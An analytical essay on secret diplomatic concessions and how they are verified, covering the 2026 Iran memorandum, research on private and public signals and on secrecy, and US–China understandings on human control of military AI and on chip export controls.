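The administration relied on an unpublished Justice Department opinion. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argues in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* that the law clearly applied, because Iran had reaffirmed in the memorandum that it would not develop nuclear weapons and had agreed to keep its programme as it was. He also doubts that anyone would enforce the law. Congress would need enough votes to override a veto, and few people could show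 the kind of injury needed to sue. The Treasury revoked the licence on 7 July, and the memorandum had expired by late August (Shelton, 2026, *Iran*).

### Inspection details and political concessions

The layout of a military site or the position of a camera can reasonably stay confidential. Outsiders can still weigh the bargain if they know that an inspection will take place, what question it is meant to answer, and that an independent body will report the result. A hidden concession is different because it changes the terms they are trying to weigh.

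The Parchin arrangement was mostly on the technical side of this line, but the question of who would take the samples is harder to classify. If inspectors could not enter, Iran would have gained something of political value through a technical document, and American commitments depended partly on the inspection process. The IAEA might have done better to ask Iran to let it publish who would collect the samples and who would watch, while keeping the photographs and locations confidential. That would have answered the critics' main question while revealing little about the base.

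The proposals of June 2026 were much closer to a hidden concession. Lillis and colleagues reported that the proposals included some understanding on whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told them there was "no national security reason" to hide the kind of information that had been public in 2015. He thought the secrecy was almost certainly meant to spare one government or the other embarrassment at home.

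The White House replied that nothing beyond the memorandum was final, and Iran had not signed the proposals. Governments normally keep unfinished terms private, as the Americans and Iranians did in Oman. But in 2013 they published an agreement before either side had to act on it. In 2026 Washington began lifting sanctions while the understandings on enrichment were still secret, so Congress could not tell what Iran had offered in return.

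## What larger studies show about private signals and hidden deals

The promises over Cuba, Taiwan, Vietnam, NATO and Iran are well documented, but they are few and not a random sample. Political scientists have tried to look beyond single cases by analysing thousands of documents, surveying people about hypothetical crises and comparing alliances. Most of this work is about threats, alliances or public opinion. Its findings apply only partly to concessions, because a threat has its effect within days or weeks, while a secret promise may have to hold for years.

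### Soviet threats over Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to pull their forces out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The confrontation continued on and off for five years. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) asked whether hostile acts, private statements or public statements most changed American views of Soviet resolve in that time. Fearon's theory of audience costs suggests that public threats would be more credible than private ones.

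They drew private statements from 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from the American missions in Bonn, Moscow and Berlin, and public statements from 10,715 broadcasts and press releases translated by an American monitoring service. They used another 3,726 documents, from the White House, to gauge how worried officials there were. They also listed 91 hostile acts from New York Times reports. In 81 of these, the other side had stopped or detained military convoys and transports. The rest included seven nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall.

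Katagiri and Min split the documents into 300-word passages and coded about 1,900 of them by hand for willingness to use force over Berlin. They trained a statistical model on those passages and used it to code the rest. They then compared the number of threats each week with the number of White House documents that week showing concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5.

The table gives their estimates of how much one more act or threat raised that number, as a percentage of the average. It counts only statements by senior Soviet officials. The ranges cover models with and without controls for factors such as American elections and other US–Soviet disputes.

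| Signal | Immediate rise in White House concern | Total rise over time |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

Even the larger effects are modest. By these estimates, five to eight private threats from senior officials produced one additional document expressing worry. The White House also had plenty of other business, and only 13 of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin.

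Katagiri and Min think private statements did better than public ones because each had a single audience. A Soviet leader speaking in public was also addressing allies and the Soviet people, so public statements varied more, from mild to hostile, and Americans found them harder to read. Soviet leaders had the same trouble reading American signals in October 1973, when the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve during the Yom Kippur War. Many of them concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate. In a shorter account of the study, Min adds that talks are less likely to be truly private when leaders begin them before lower officials have worked through the issues.

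The evidence for ranking private threats above public ones is weaker than it looks in the table. In the model with controls, the coefficient for private threats is 0.092, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.034. For public threats it is 0.048, with a standard error of 0.065. Only the private effect is clearly different from zero. But the gap between the two is 0.044, which is less than the standard error of the public estimate alone, so the effects could easily be equal. The evidence for a gap is somewhat stronger when the model counts everyone's statements, not just those of senior officials.

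Katagiri and Min also infer influence from timing. If private threats and White House concern rose in the same week, they assume that the threats helped cause the concern. But some White House documents may only repeat what was said in private. One of their examples, from August 1961, records what Khrushchev had said privately about going to war over access to Berlin. The five months around the building of the Wall, when the danger was greatest, also contain too few weeks to estimate the effect separately.

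The study is good evidence that officials noticed private messages and took them seriously. That matters for concessions too, since a private offer is useless if officials miss it among the day's cables. But believing a private promise is harder than noticing one, and the study did not code the Berlin documents for promises.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) reports a survey experiment in which 1,203 American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in an invented situation. It used a conjoint design, in which researchers vary several features of the situation at random and estimate the effect of each. Both public and private threats made respondents think the country was more likely to stand firm, but public threats had a slightly larger effect, the reverse of the earlier ranking. The effect of public threats also varied with domestic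 conditions, which fits Fearon's theory.

These results can be reconciled, and neither study supports the view that private statements are worthless. A survey respondent reads a short description and can hardly miss the threat, while officials in 1961 had to pick it out of thousands of broadcasts. Public threats may carry slightly more weight when everyone notices them, but lose that advantage when there are many other messages to sort through. Survey respondents also lack officials' years of experience with the other side, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how a White House interprets signals from Moscow.

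### How people judge secrecy

Leaders hide concessions partly because they expect the public to punish them for conceding. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) tested how much Americans object to secrecy itself, in three experiments of about 1,000 adults each. Respondents read about a repressive dictator whom rebels were trying to overthrow, or a civil war that threatened to spread. The American government intervened, either telling the public or keeping the operation completely secret. Respondents rated its actions on a seven-point scale, then learned whether the operation had worked and rated them again.

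Before respondents knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in two of the experiments and by 0.9 in the third, where they also read that military experts thought secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. Once they knew the result, that drop shrank to between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points in all three. Myrick found that success affected approval 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy did, depending on the model.

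These cases involved covert operations, in which everyone could agree on what success meant, but people often disagree about whether a concession was a success. If they judged secret concessions as they judged these operations, a leader who had avoided a war would have little to fear from exposure. Kennedy's critics, however, could have called the removal of the Jupiters a defeat even though there was no war, and pointed to a specific loss. The third experiment may be a better guide to the years after 1963, when the missiles were gone and secrecy no longer helped to remove them.

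*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) deals more directly with secret agreements. In its experiment, American adults judged security and economic agreements, with the government's reason for negotiating in secret varied at random. They generally disliked secrecy, but accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information or made agreement more likely. They were less tolerant when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Kennedy had reasons of both kinds, so the public's reaction to news of his secret deal might have depended on which reason it believed.

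Europeans seem to dislike closed negotiations too. *Wheeling and Dealing Behind Closed Doors* reports a German experiment on trade and environmental agreements in which people were almost 16 per cent less likely to approve of an agreement negotiated secretly than an otherwise identical one negotiated openly. The respondents knew the terms, so the figure measures dislike of a closed process, not anger at discovering a hidden term.

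Partial disclosure can work in a government's favour. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on comments by unnamed officials. Such comments can raise support for using force because people infer that the policy will succeed. Hints that a settlement went beyond its published terms might reassure people in the same way, but they might also prompt a search for the missing terms.

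No published experiment seems to have tested how voters judge a leader after learning that he or she secretly gave an adversary something to end a crisis. A useful one would compare an open concession, the same concession made secretly and later exposed, and a refusal to concede. It would also have to vary whether war followed. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether an exposed secret concession hurts a leader more than an open one. The earlier worked example, with its invented figures of 14 and 9, is based on the assumption that it does.

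### Secret alliances and the start of conflicts

In a 2016 article, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied a different kind of hidden commitment, the secret alliance, to see whether conflicts start because both sides are too confident. Secret alliances suit this question because they make a state stronger than its opponent realises. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities exceed what its opponent expects, and concluded that such mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict.

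In a hypothetical example, two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. The first state has a secret ally and knows that it has a 0.7 chance of winning. It expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will not settle for less than 60. The second state doesn't know about the ally and gives the first only a 0.4 chance. It expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and will leave the first no more than 50, so no division satisfies both. If the second state knew about the ally, it would expect only 20 from a war and could leave the first as much as 80. Any share for the first state between 60 and 80 would then prevent the war.

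Secret concessions to an adversary usually avoid this danger, because the adversary knows about them. In October 1962 the promise about Turkey did not leave Kennedy and Khrushchev with conflicting estimates of each other's strength. The danger returns when the deal is hidden from someone who might fight. Chiang Kai-shek could have attacked the mainland in 1962 expecting American help that Washington had privately told Beijing it would not give. Thieu signed an agreement expecting American bombers that never came. An ally that overestimates its support may take risks it would avoid if it knew the terms.

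The finding is therefore more informative about how hidden commitments can affect outsiders than about whether the parties keep them. Bas and Schub could also study only alliances that eventually became known, a limit that applies to any count of secret agreements.

### The deals that nobody counts

Gill and Spirling (2014) write in *Dimensions of Diplomacy* that researchers who study secret diplomacy must work either with a few cases that may be unusual or with records that governments have censored. They tried to avoid the censorship by using about 163,000 leaked American cables, written between 2005 and 2010 and published by WikiLeaks. Roughly 97,000 of these were Confidential or Secret. None was Top Secret, so the leak left out the most closely guarded material.

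Their results also show why counting classified documents is a poor way to count hidden deals. Diplomats restricted cables on some subjects, such as arms control, much more than cables on others, such as travel. But within a subject, the restricted cables differed from the open ones mainly in reporting private meetings with foreign officials, and much diplomatic secrecy simply protects the person who spoke.

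Official archives have gaps where records of hidden deals would be. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), an analysis of 918,083 American diplomatic records, found that officials were especially protective of records on international negotiations and military operations. Some records had been withdrawn, and others were missing the message text. A missing cable does not necessarily conceal a deal, but a researcher who treats the surviving cables as a fair sample will probably undercount hidden deals.

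The records are also more complete for some governments than for others. Katagiri and Min could use a nearly complete American collection on Berlin, in which officials had blacked out passages in fewer than 1 per cent of the declassified documents. The Soviet record on Cuba and the Chinese record on the Warsaw assurance of 1962 are much thinner. A list of known promises will therefore overrepresent American ones, and may make Washington look unusually ready to concede in private.

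Secret promises that never come to light can have a large effect on any success rate. Suppose historians know of 20 secret promises, of which governments kept 8 and broke 12, and another 15 remain undiscovered.

| Promises counted | Kept | Broken | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 known ones | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| With 15 unknown ones, 13 of them kept | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| With 15 unknown ones, 2 of them kept | 10 | 25 | 29% |

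Five unknown promises, all kept, would be enough to reverse the first impression, because they would bring the total to 13 kept out of 25, just over half.

Kept promises may be more likely to be missing from the record. Someone who has been let down has a motive to talk, as Nguyen Tien Hung did when he released Nixon's letters on the day Saigon fell. When a promise is kept, both governments may prefer to stay quiet about it. But a leader who accepted a worthless promise may also want to hide the mistake, and the Cuban promise became famous even though Kennedy kept it. The direction of the bias is therefore a guess, and its size is unknown.

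Even a complete list would mislead anyone who used it to compare secret talks with open ones, because leaders don't choose between them at random. Suppose there are 100 hard disputes and 100 easy ones. Leaders take 80 of the hard disputes into secret talks and settle 40 (50 per cent), and they settle 6 of the 20 they discuss openly (30 per cent). They take only 20 of the easy disputes into secret talks and settle 19 (95 per cent), and they settle 72 of the 80 they discuss openly (90 per cent). Secret talks do better with both kinds of dispute, but overall they settle 59 disputes out of 100 while open talks settle 78, so secrecy looks harmful.

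The bias could also make secrecy look more effective than it is, if leaders made hidden promises mainly when they could carry them out without needing a legislature or an ally. To correct for either bias, a researcher would have to know how hard each dispute already was to settle when leaders chose how to negotiate, and even the negotiators were often unsure.

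## Military AI: the US–China understandings on human control

None of these studies covers a promise about how an army uses its software, the kind Washington and Beijing have begun to make to each other. In 2024 their leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 an American cabinet secretary announced that they had agreed on something much wider, a human role in all major military action. The nuclear statement is short, but both governments published it. The scope of the later understanding is much less clear, as is whether Beijing would describe it the same way.

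### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither signed anything, and Biden had two months left in office, but each government included the affirmation in its published summary of the meeting, so anyone could check that the two versions matched.

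The Lima statement was a small concession for both leaders, since neither government was known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It was also narrower than existing US policy. The 2022 nuclear policy review called for a human role in the steps that inform a president's decision as well as in the decision itself. A human carried out one of those steps in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A president who launched because of a false alarm from an AI warning system would not breach the Lima statement, because a human would still have made the decision.

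Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's readout explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Fudan University, says the summit made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

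AI was more prominent when Xi visited Washington in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to use the Trump administration's term for the technology, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. In China's summary, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Stan (2026) took the headline *‘Always under human control’* from Xi's message to Trump, so Xi was already using that phrase two months before Shenzhen.

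### What Bessent announced and what Xi said

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television network CNBC that an agreement on military AI was among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

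- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version applies to every military decision an AI makes. The other two apply only to "major" decisions, and the last covers only how an operation starts. Under the last version, a general could order an attack and then leave the software to choose targets. Reuters also wrote that the agreement required "other safeguards", but did not describe them or cite any text.

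The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, reports no response from Trump, and doesn't mention military decisions. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua also writes "artificial intelligence", even though the White House had said in September that both sides would use the new term.

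The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), the official fact sheet, covers the whole trip, including the Philippines, and came out on the day of Bessent's interview. Trump's own remarks in Shenzhen were mostly about avoiding limits on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* reports that he vowed in a speech there to block any "globalist regulation" of it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump's remarks do not contradict Bessent, because a president can oppose global rules and still accept a narrow understanding with one rival.

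| Statement | Form in which the public has it | What it covers | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Matching passages in two readouts | The decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control; warning systems |
| Xi, November 2026 | Chinese readout, as Xi's own view | All AI | What counts as control; any military use |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Television interview reported by Reuters | "Any" military decisions, then only "major" ones | "Involved", "major" and "autonomous" |

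Most likely, Xi repeated a general principle, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent described the exchange in military terms. Alternatively, the leaders may have made a specific promise that Beijing chose not to publish. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

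The undefined words matter because the two militaries have used them differently. A Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if it could not be stopped once started and could learn beyond what its makers expected. Very few weapons an army would want fit that description. Each government could therefore say that humans are in control and mean only that it is following its existing policy.

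The Treasury secretary does not command any weapons either, so the Pentagon would have to turn the American promise into orders. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, would have to do the same in China.

Like Baker's assurance to Gorbachev in 1990, the understanding has no agreed scope. If an American system fires on a Chinese ship without human approval, Beijing could quote Bessent's first version and Washington could reply with the second. Lipson's test for an unstated bargain is whether one side complains of betrayal. That test would be hard to apply here, because both sides could sincerely cite the same interview.

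### Why a missile is easier to check

In 1963 Soviet officials could learn from the Turkish press that the United States was removing its Jupiter missiles, a physical change that either happened or didn't. Keeping a promise of human control produces no such visible evidence. A missile flies the same way whether an officer approved the launch or a computer decided on it, and the approval takes place inside a headquarters or vehicle that the other side cannot enter.

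Human involvement is also a matter of degree. A person may choose each target, approve a list drawn up by software, or mark out an area and let the weapon search for targets there for six hours. A person may also just monitor the weapon, with the power to stop it. An officer who approves 120 targets in an hour has 30 seconds for each and will mostly be relying on the software. All of these arrangements involve a human, and an analyst cannot tell from a satellite photograph which one is in use.

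"Major" is also hard to define. Warships in both navies carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow, and neither navy is likely to give them up. A strike on an airbase is plainly major, but sinking one unoccupied patrol boat or shutting down a radar for ten minutes with a cyberattack is harder to classify. The two governments could set a threshold by the number of people at risk, the type of target or the territory attacked, but they have not announced one. In a crisis, the side that attacked would have a strong incentive to call its action minor.

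Inspections help much less when a breach is only a change of software. If a country has 200 launchers and has secretly removed human control from 10 of them, inspectors who examine 20 at random have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. A government hiding a forbidden missile would have to move or dismantle it before each visit, which satellites might detect. With software, a technician can load the permitted version before the inspectors arrive and the other one after they leave, so the chance of finding the breach falls to almost nothing, however many launchers they open.

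Some limits avoid this problem by restricting hardware. The 1979 SALT II treaty provided for visible design differences between bombers that carried cruise missiles and similar aircraft that did not. A ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed aircraft would work similarly, because a cockpit is hard to fake. But it would cover only cases where the human is aboard, and most military AI supports people who are elsewhere.

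### A hypothetical promise about uncrewed submarines

The US and Chinese navies are both developing large uncrewed submarines. The two governments could confidentially promise each other that no AI would start a strike from an armed one, and that a named officer would approve every firing. Such a promise could hardly be more precise. It would specify a class of weapon and avoid the word "major", and both governments would promise the same thing.

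The promise would be hardest to keep once a war had begun. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so a submerged vehicle may be out of contact for days. If it has to wait for an officer's approval, it may lose its target or give itself away by rising to receive a message. If the enemy were jamming communications, an admiral would be strongly tempted to let the vehicle act alone.

#### Who would have to know

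Nine people knew about the offer to remove the Jupiter missiles when Robert Kennedy made it. Far more would have to know about a promise on submarines, starting with the president and the defence secretary. The commander in the Pacific, the officers who write the rules for using force, the engineers who build the firing system and the people who test it would have to know at least part of it. Congress controls the money for any redesign. A fleet might have dozens of people who could tell that something had changed.

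They would not all need to know why. The Pentagon could issue the rule as an ordinary safety measure, much as it presented the Jupiters' removal as modernisation. If the promise were non-binding and made under military authority, the exemption in the Case–Zablocki Act might allow the administration to withhold it from Congress too. But removing the Jupiters was a single act, while someone would have to enforce this rule for as long as the submarines were in service. An officer who thought it was only a safety measure could waive it in an emergency without realising that this broke a promise to China. Japan and Australia, which plan operations with the American navy, might also count on submarines that could not fire when needed.

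Fewer outsiders can watch the Chinese navy, and a small group is enough to load different software. By Yoder and Spaniel's reasoning, seeing no signs of hostility would therefore do little to reassure Washington.

#### What each side could show

A navy could fit each vehicle with an electronic lock that blocks firing until a code arrives from shore. American nuclear weapons have carried similar locks since the 1960s. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of removing the Jupiter missiles, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Visiting officers could watch a submarine fail to fire when ordered to without the code, and they could do so without learning anything about its sonar or how it picks targets. But they could not rule out that the submarine's software held a copy of the code.

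The navies could also exchange sealed records. Every hour, each would run its log of firing requests and approvals through a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters, and send the other navy only the string. Changing one letter of the log would produce a different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the log. If a torpedo later sank a ship, the navy that fired it could hand over that hour's log, and the other could repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody had altered the log since.

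This would reveal nothing in peacetime and could be very useful after an accident. But it proves only that the log is unchanged, so a false entry would pass the test if somebody wrote it before the hour was up. The vehicle could also have a second way of firing that the log does not record. Even from an accurate log, nobody could tell whether the officer thought about the decision or simply pressed a button.

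| Evidence | What the other side could learn | What it would expose | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the order to the fleet | What officers are supposed to do | Some procedure | Issue a different order in private |
| A demonstration of the lock | That the vehicle can be made to wait | Little beyond the lock itself | Store the code on board |
| Sealed hourly logs | That nobody rewrote the record later | Nothing, until a dispute | Log a false approval, or bypass the log |
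| Inspection of the software | Much more about how firing works | Targeting methods and weaknesses | Load another version afterwards |

Only a software inspection would answer most of the question, but neither navy could accept one, because a rival who knew how the submarine recognised its targets could learn to hide from it.

#### How a breach might come out

A spy, a defector or a disgruntled engineer could reveal a breach. One government might also recover the other's wrecked submarine and examine its computer, or find that a vehicle had fired when no message could have reached it. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because an officer could have approved the attack before the vehicle lost contact.

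If the government that found the breach complained in detail, it could expose the spy or show how well it can track submarines. A vaguer complaint would invite a denial, and going public would reveal a promise that the government had hidden from its own people and allies. The first clear evidence might also be an attack, when a complaint would come too late to help.

#### What a public declaration would add

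More people would have reason to enforce a public version, though it would be no easier to inspect. Legislators could ask about it in hearings, allies could base plans on it, and an engineer told to remove the lock would know that this broke a national commitment. A successor would inherit the commitment and could not drop it unnoticed. Other countries could also join it.

Secrecy is less useful here than it was in the Cuban missile crisis. Neither Trump nor Xi is likely to suffer politically at home for declaring that humans should decide when to attack, and Bessent willingly announced it on television. The case for hiding the terms would be stronger if the bargain were lopsided, for example if Washington limited a weapon that it expected to use in defence of Taiwan and got something unrelated in return. But secrecy would also hide the concession from the people whose safety it affected.

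There is a case for keeping some details confidential, including the design of the lock, the logs and the locations of the vehicles. The two governments could publish the principle and the class of weapon while their navies kept the evidence between themselves. The division was roughly the same in the Iran case, where the political terms were public and the inspection details were confidential.

### Narrow limits, open-ended talks and unequal burdens

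Some specialists want a few precise limits. In a 2021 paper on AI and international stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that nuclear powers agree to strict human control over launch decisions and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms. Such limits are easy to explain and do not require governments to define AI in general. But governments most readily accept limits on systems they did not want to automate anyway. They are more tempted to automate drones, air defence and submarines, where a faster reaction may decide a battle.

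Others put more weight on continuing talks, with or without signed limits. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that Biden and Xi should begin with a private conversation about the dangers of AI. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, considers the start of institution-building on mutual vulnerabilities a profound but overlooked result of the May summit. Another Fudan University commentary treats preventing AI risks as a key subject for future dialogue and approvingly cites the American columnist Thomas Friedman's call for cooperation on human control. Regular meetings would give officers from both countries a chance to find out what the other side means by "control" before they need to know. But talks can also go on for years without changing any weapons, and two governments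 can easily leave a meeting with different accounts of it, as happened in Shenzhen.

Chinese officials have reasons to worry that limits on military AI would constrain China more than the United States. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Inspectors who visit a smaller force see a larger share of it, and the navy with worse undersea communications would lose more by promising to wait for a human decision. Bessent may have added to the suspicion when he announced the understanding. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Washington had tightened its chip rules that week. He insisted that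 the rivalry would not affect the promise, but a Chinese planner might still conclude that Washington wants restraint from a rival it is trying to keep behind.

Americans can make the opposite complaint, that an American breach is more likely to come out than a Chinese one, because the United States has a freer press, more lawsuits and a legislature that can demand documents. Washington therefore has more reason than Beijing to insist on evidence, and Beijing has more reason to resist showing it.

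Very few of these proposals have anything to do with secret terms:

| Proposal | Does it involve secrecy? |
|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, as affirmed in 2024 | No; a public statement |
| Horowitz and Scharre's limits on nuclear launch and uncrewed platforms | No; cooperation in general |
| Regular official talks on AI risk | No; cooperation in general, though the talks may be confidential |
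| Kissinger and Allison's conversation between leaders | Yes, for the talks but not for any resulting terms |
| The hypothetical submarine promise | Yes, for the terms themselves |

Nuclear issues may also need to involve a wider group of countries. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held three-way talks in China in the same week and reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). The 2024 statement bound only Washington and Beijing, and only loosely.

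Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. If both readouts included the same sentence about human control of conventional strikes, as both did about nuclear weapons in 2024, compliance would still be hard to verify. But each government would at least have told its own officers and the other side's what it thinks it has promised.

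## Chip controls: licences, truces and undisclosed terms

Since 2025 Washington and Beijing have repeatedly accused each other of breaking promises about export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods abroad, often because nobody had published the terms. Such promises should still be easier to check than promises about weapons, because Beijing can read a new American export rule on the day it comes out but cannot see who approves an American missile launch.

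### Conceding with a licence

An American company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. Other departments can also review the application. BIS may start with a presumption of denial or judge each case on its merits, and it can attach conditions about the buyer, the quantity and the use.

Washington can therefore make a concession by approving licence applications, relaxing the standard for judging them, or holding back a rule that officials have already drafted. BIS publishes its rules, but the law keeps most applications confidential, and BIS can impose a new requirement on a single company by private letter. Outsiders may have no way to tell that a rule was held back.

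A government can also leave a published rule unenforced. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. That concession was public and not aimed at Beijing, but a president could make a similar one quietly.

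### Geneva, London and Busan

By April 2025 the United States and China had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent. In Geneva on 12 May they agreed to cut them for 90 days and published a joint statement. China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

On 4 April China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. After Geneva it suspended measures against named American companies but kept the licence requirement. Because the requirement applied to buyers everywhere, it was arguably not a measure against the United States. Washington had expected China to allow exports of the metals. When China was slow to issue licences, Trump wrote on 30 May that it had "totally violated" the agreement.

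The day after the Geneva statement, BIS warned that using AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Later that month, it restricted sales of chip-design software to China through letters to the software's makers. China's commerce ministry said these steps undermined the Geneva consensus, but the joint statement contained no American promise to stop adding export controls. The American and Chinese complaints both concerned matters that the published text did not clearly cover.

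Negotiators met again in London in June and agreed on a framework for carrying out the Geneva deal, but did not publish the framework. Trump announced that China would supply magnets and rare earths "up front". The Chinese ministry said only that it would approve applications that met its rules. Washington lifted the restrictions on design software a few weeks later.

In September the two sides held talks in Madrid, again without publishing a joint text. Two weeks later BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm they owned at least half of, including thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which covered even some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Its commerce ministry complained that Washington had imposed a string of restrictions since Madrid. The American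 trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the Chinese controls a power grab over global supply chains, and Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff.

Trump and Xi settled this dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. They issued no joint statement, but their governments separately described the same main exchange, in which China would suspend the October controls and the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule, each for a year. The White House also said that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which it called the "de facto removal" of controls China had imposed since 2023. China's initial account did not mention these licences.

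### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would still need a licence to sell the chip there. In June officials said that the H20 restrictions were not up for negotiation, but in July Nvidia said that officials had assured it that it would get licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that Washington had used in Geneva and London.

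This is the best-supported case of an American concession missing from the public account of a truce, because two cabinet secretaries confirmed it on the record. But both had a reason to make an unpopular decision look like a good trade. China's commerce ministry said Washington had offered the sales on its own initiative. The two governments therefore disagreed about whether there had been an exchange, as Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had over the Jupiter missiles.

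In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales in China. Trump told reporters he had first asked for 20 per cent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation. This may be partly because the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee to process a licence. Chinese regulators, meanwhile, were discouraging companies from buying the H20, which suggests that Beijing no longer much wanted the sales Washington had allowed.

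The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he had told Xi the United States would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. BIS changed its licensing policy in early 2026.

Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, described the negotiation to two House committees on 1 December 2026, a few weeks after resigning as chief executive. He said that Trump had started at 50 per cent (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang had suggested 15 per cent and accepted 25 when Trump settled on it. He called the chance to sell in China "a big gift for us" and said that Nvidia would pay the same share on its more advanced Blackwell chips if asked. He repeatedly said that he could not recall details of his dealings with the administration. Before the interview,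 the White House counsel's office had emailed him, urging him to consider how disclosure might affect foreign policy.

Huang's testimony is good evidence about a bargain between Trump and Nvidia, but it does not show that Trump promised Xi the licences or received anything from him in return.

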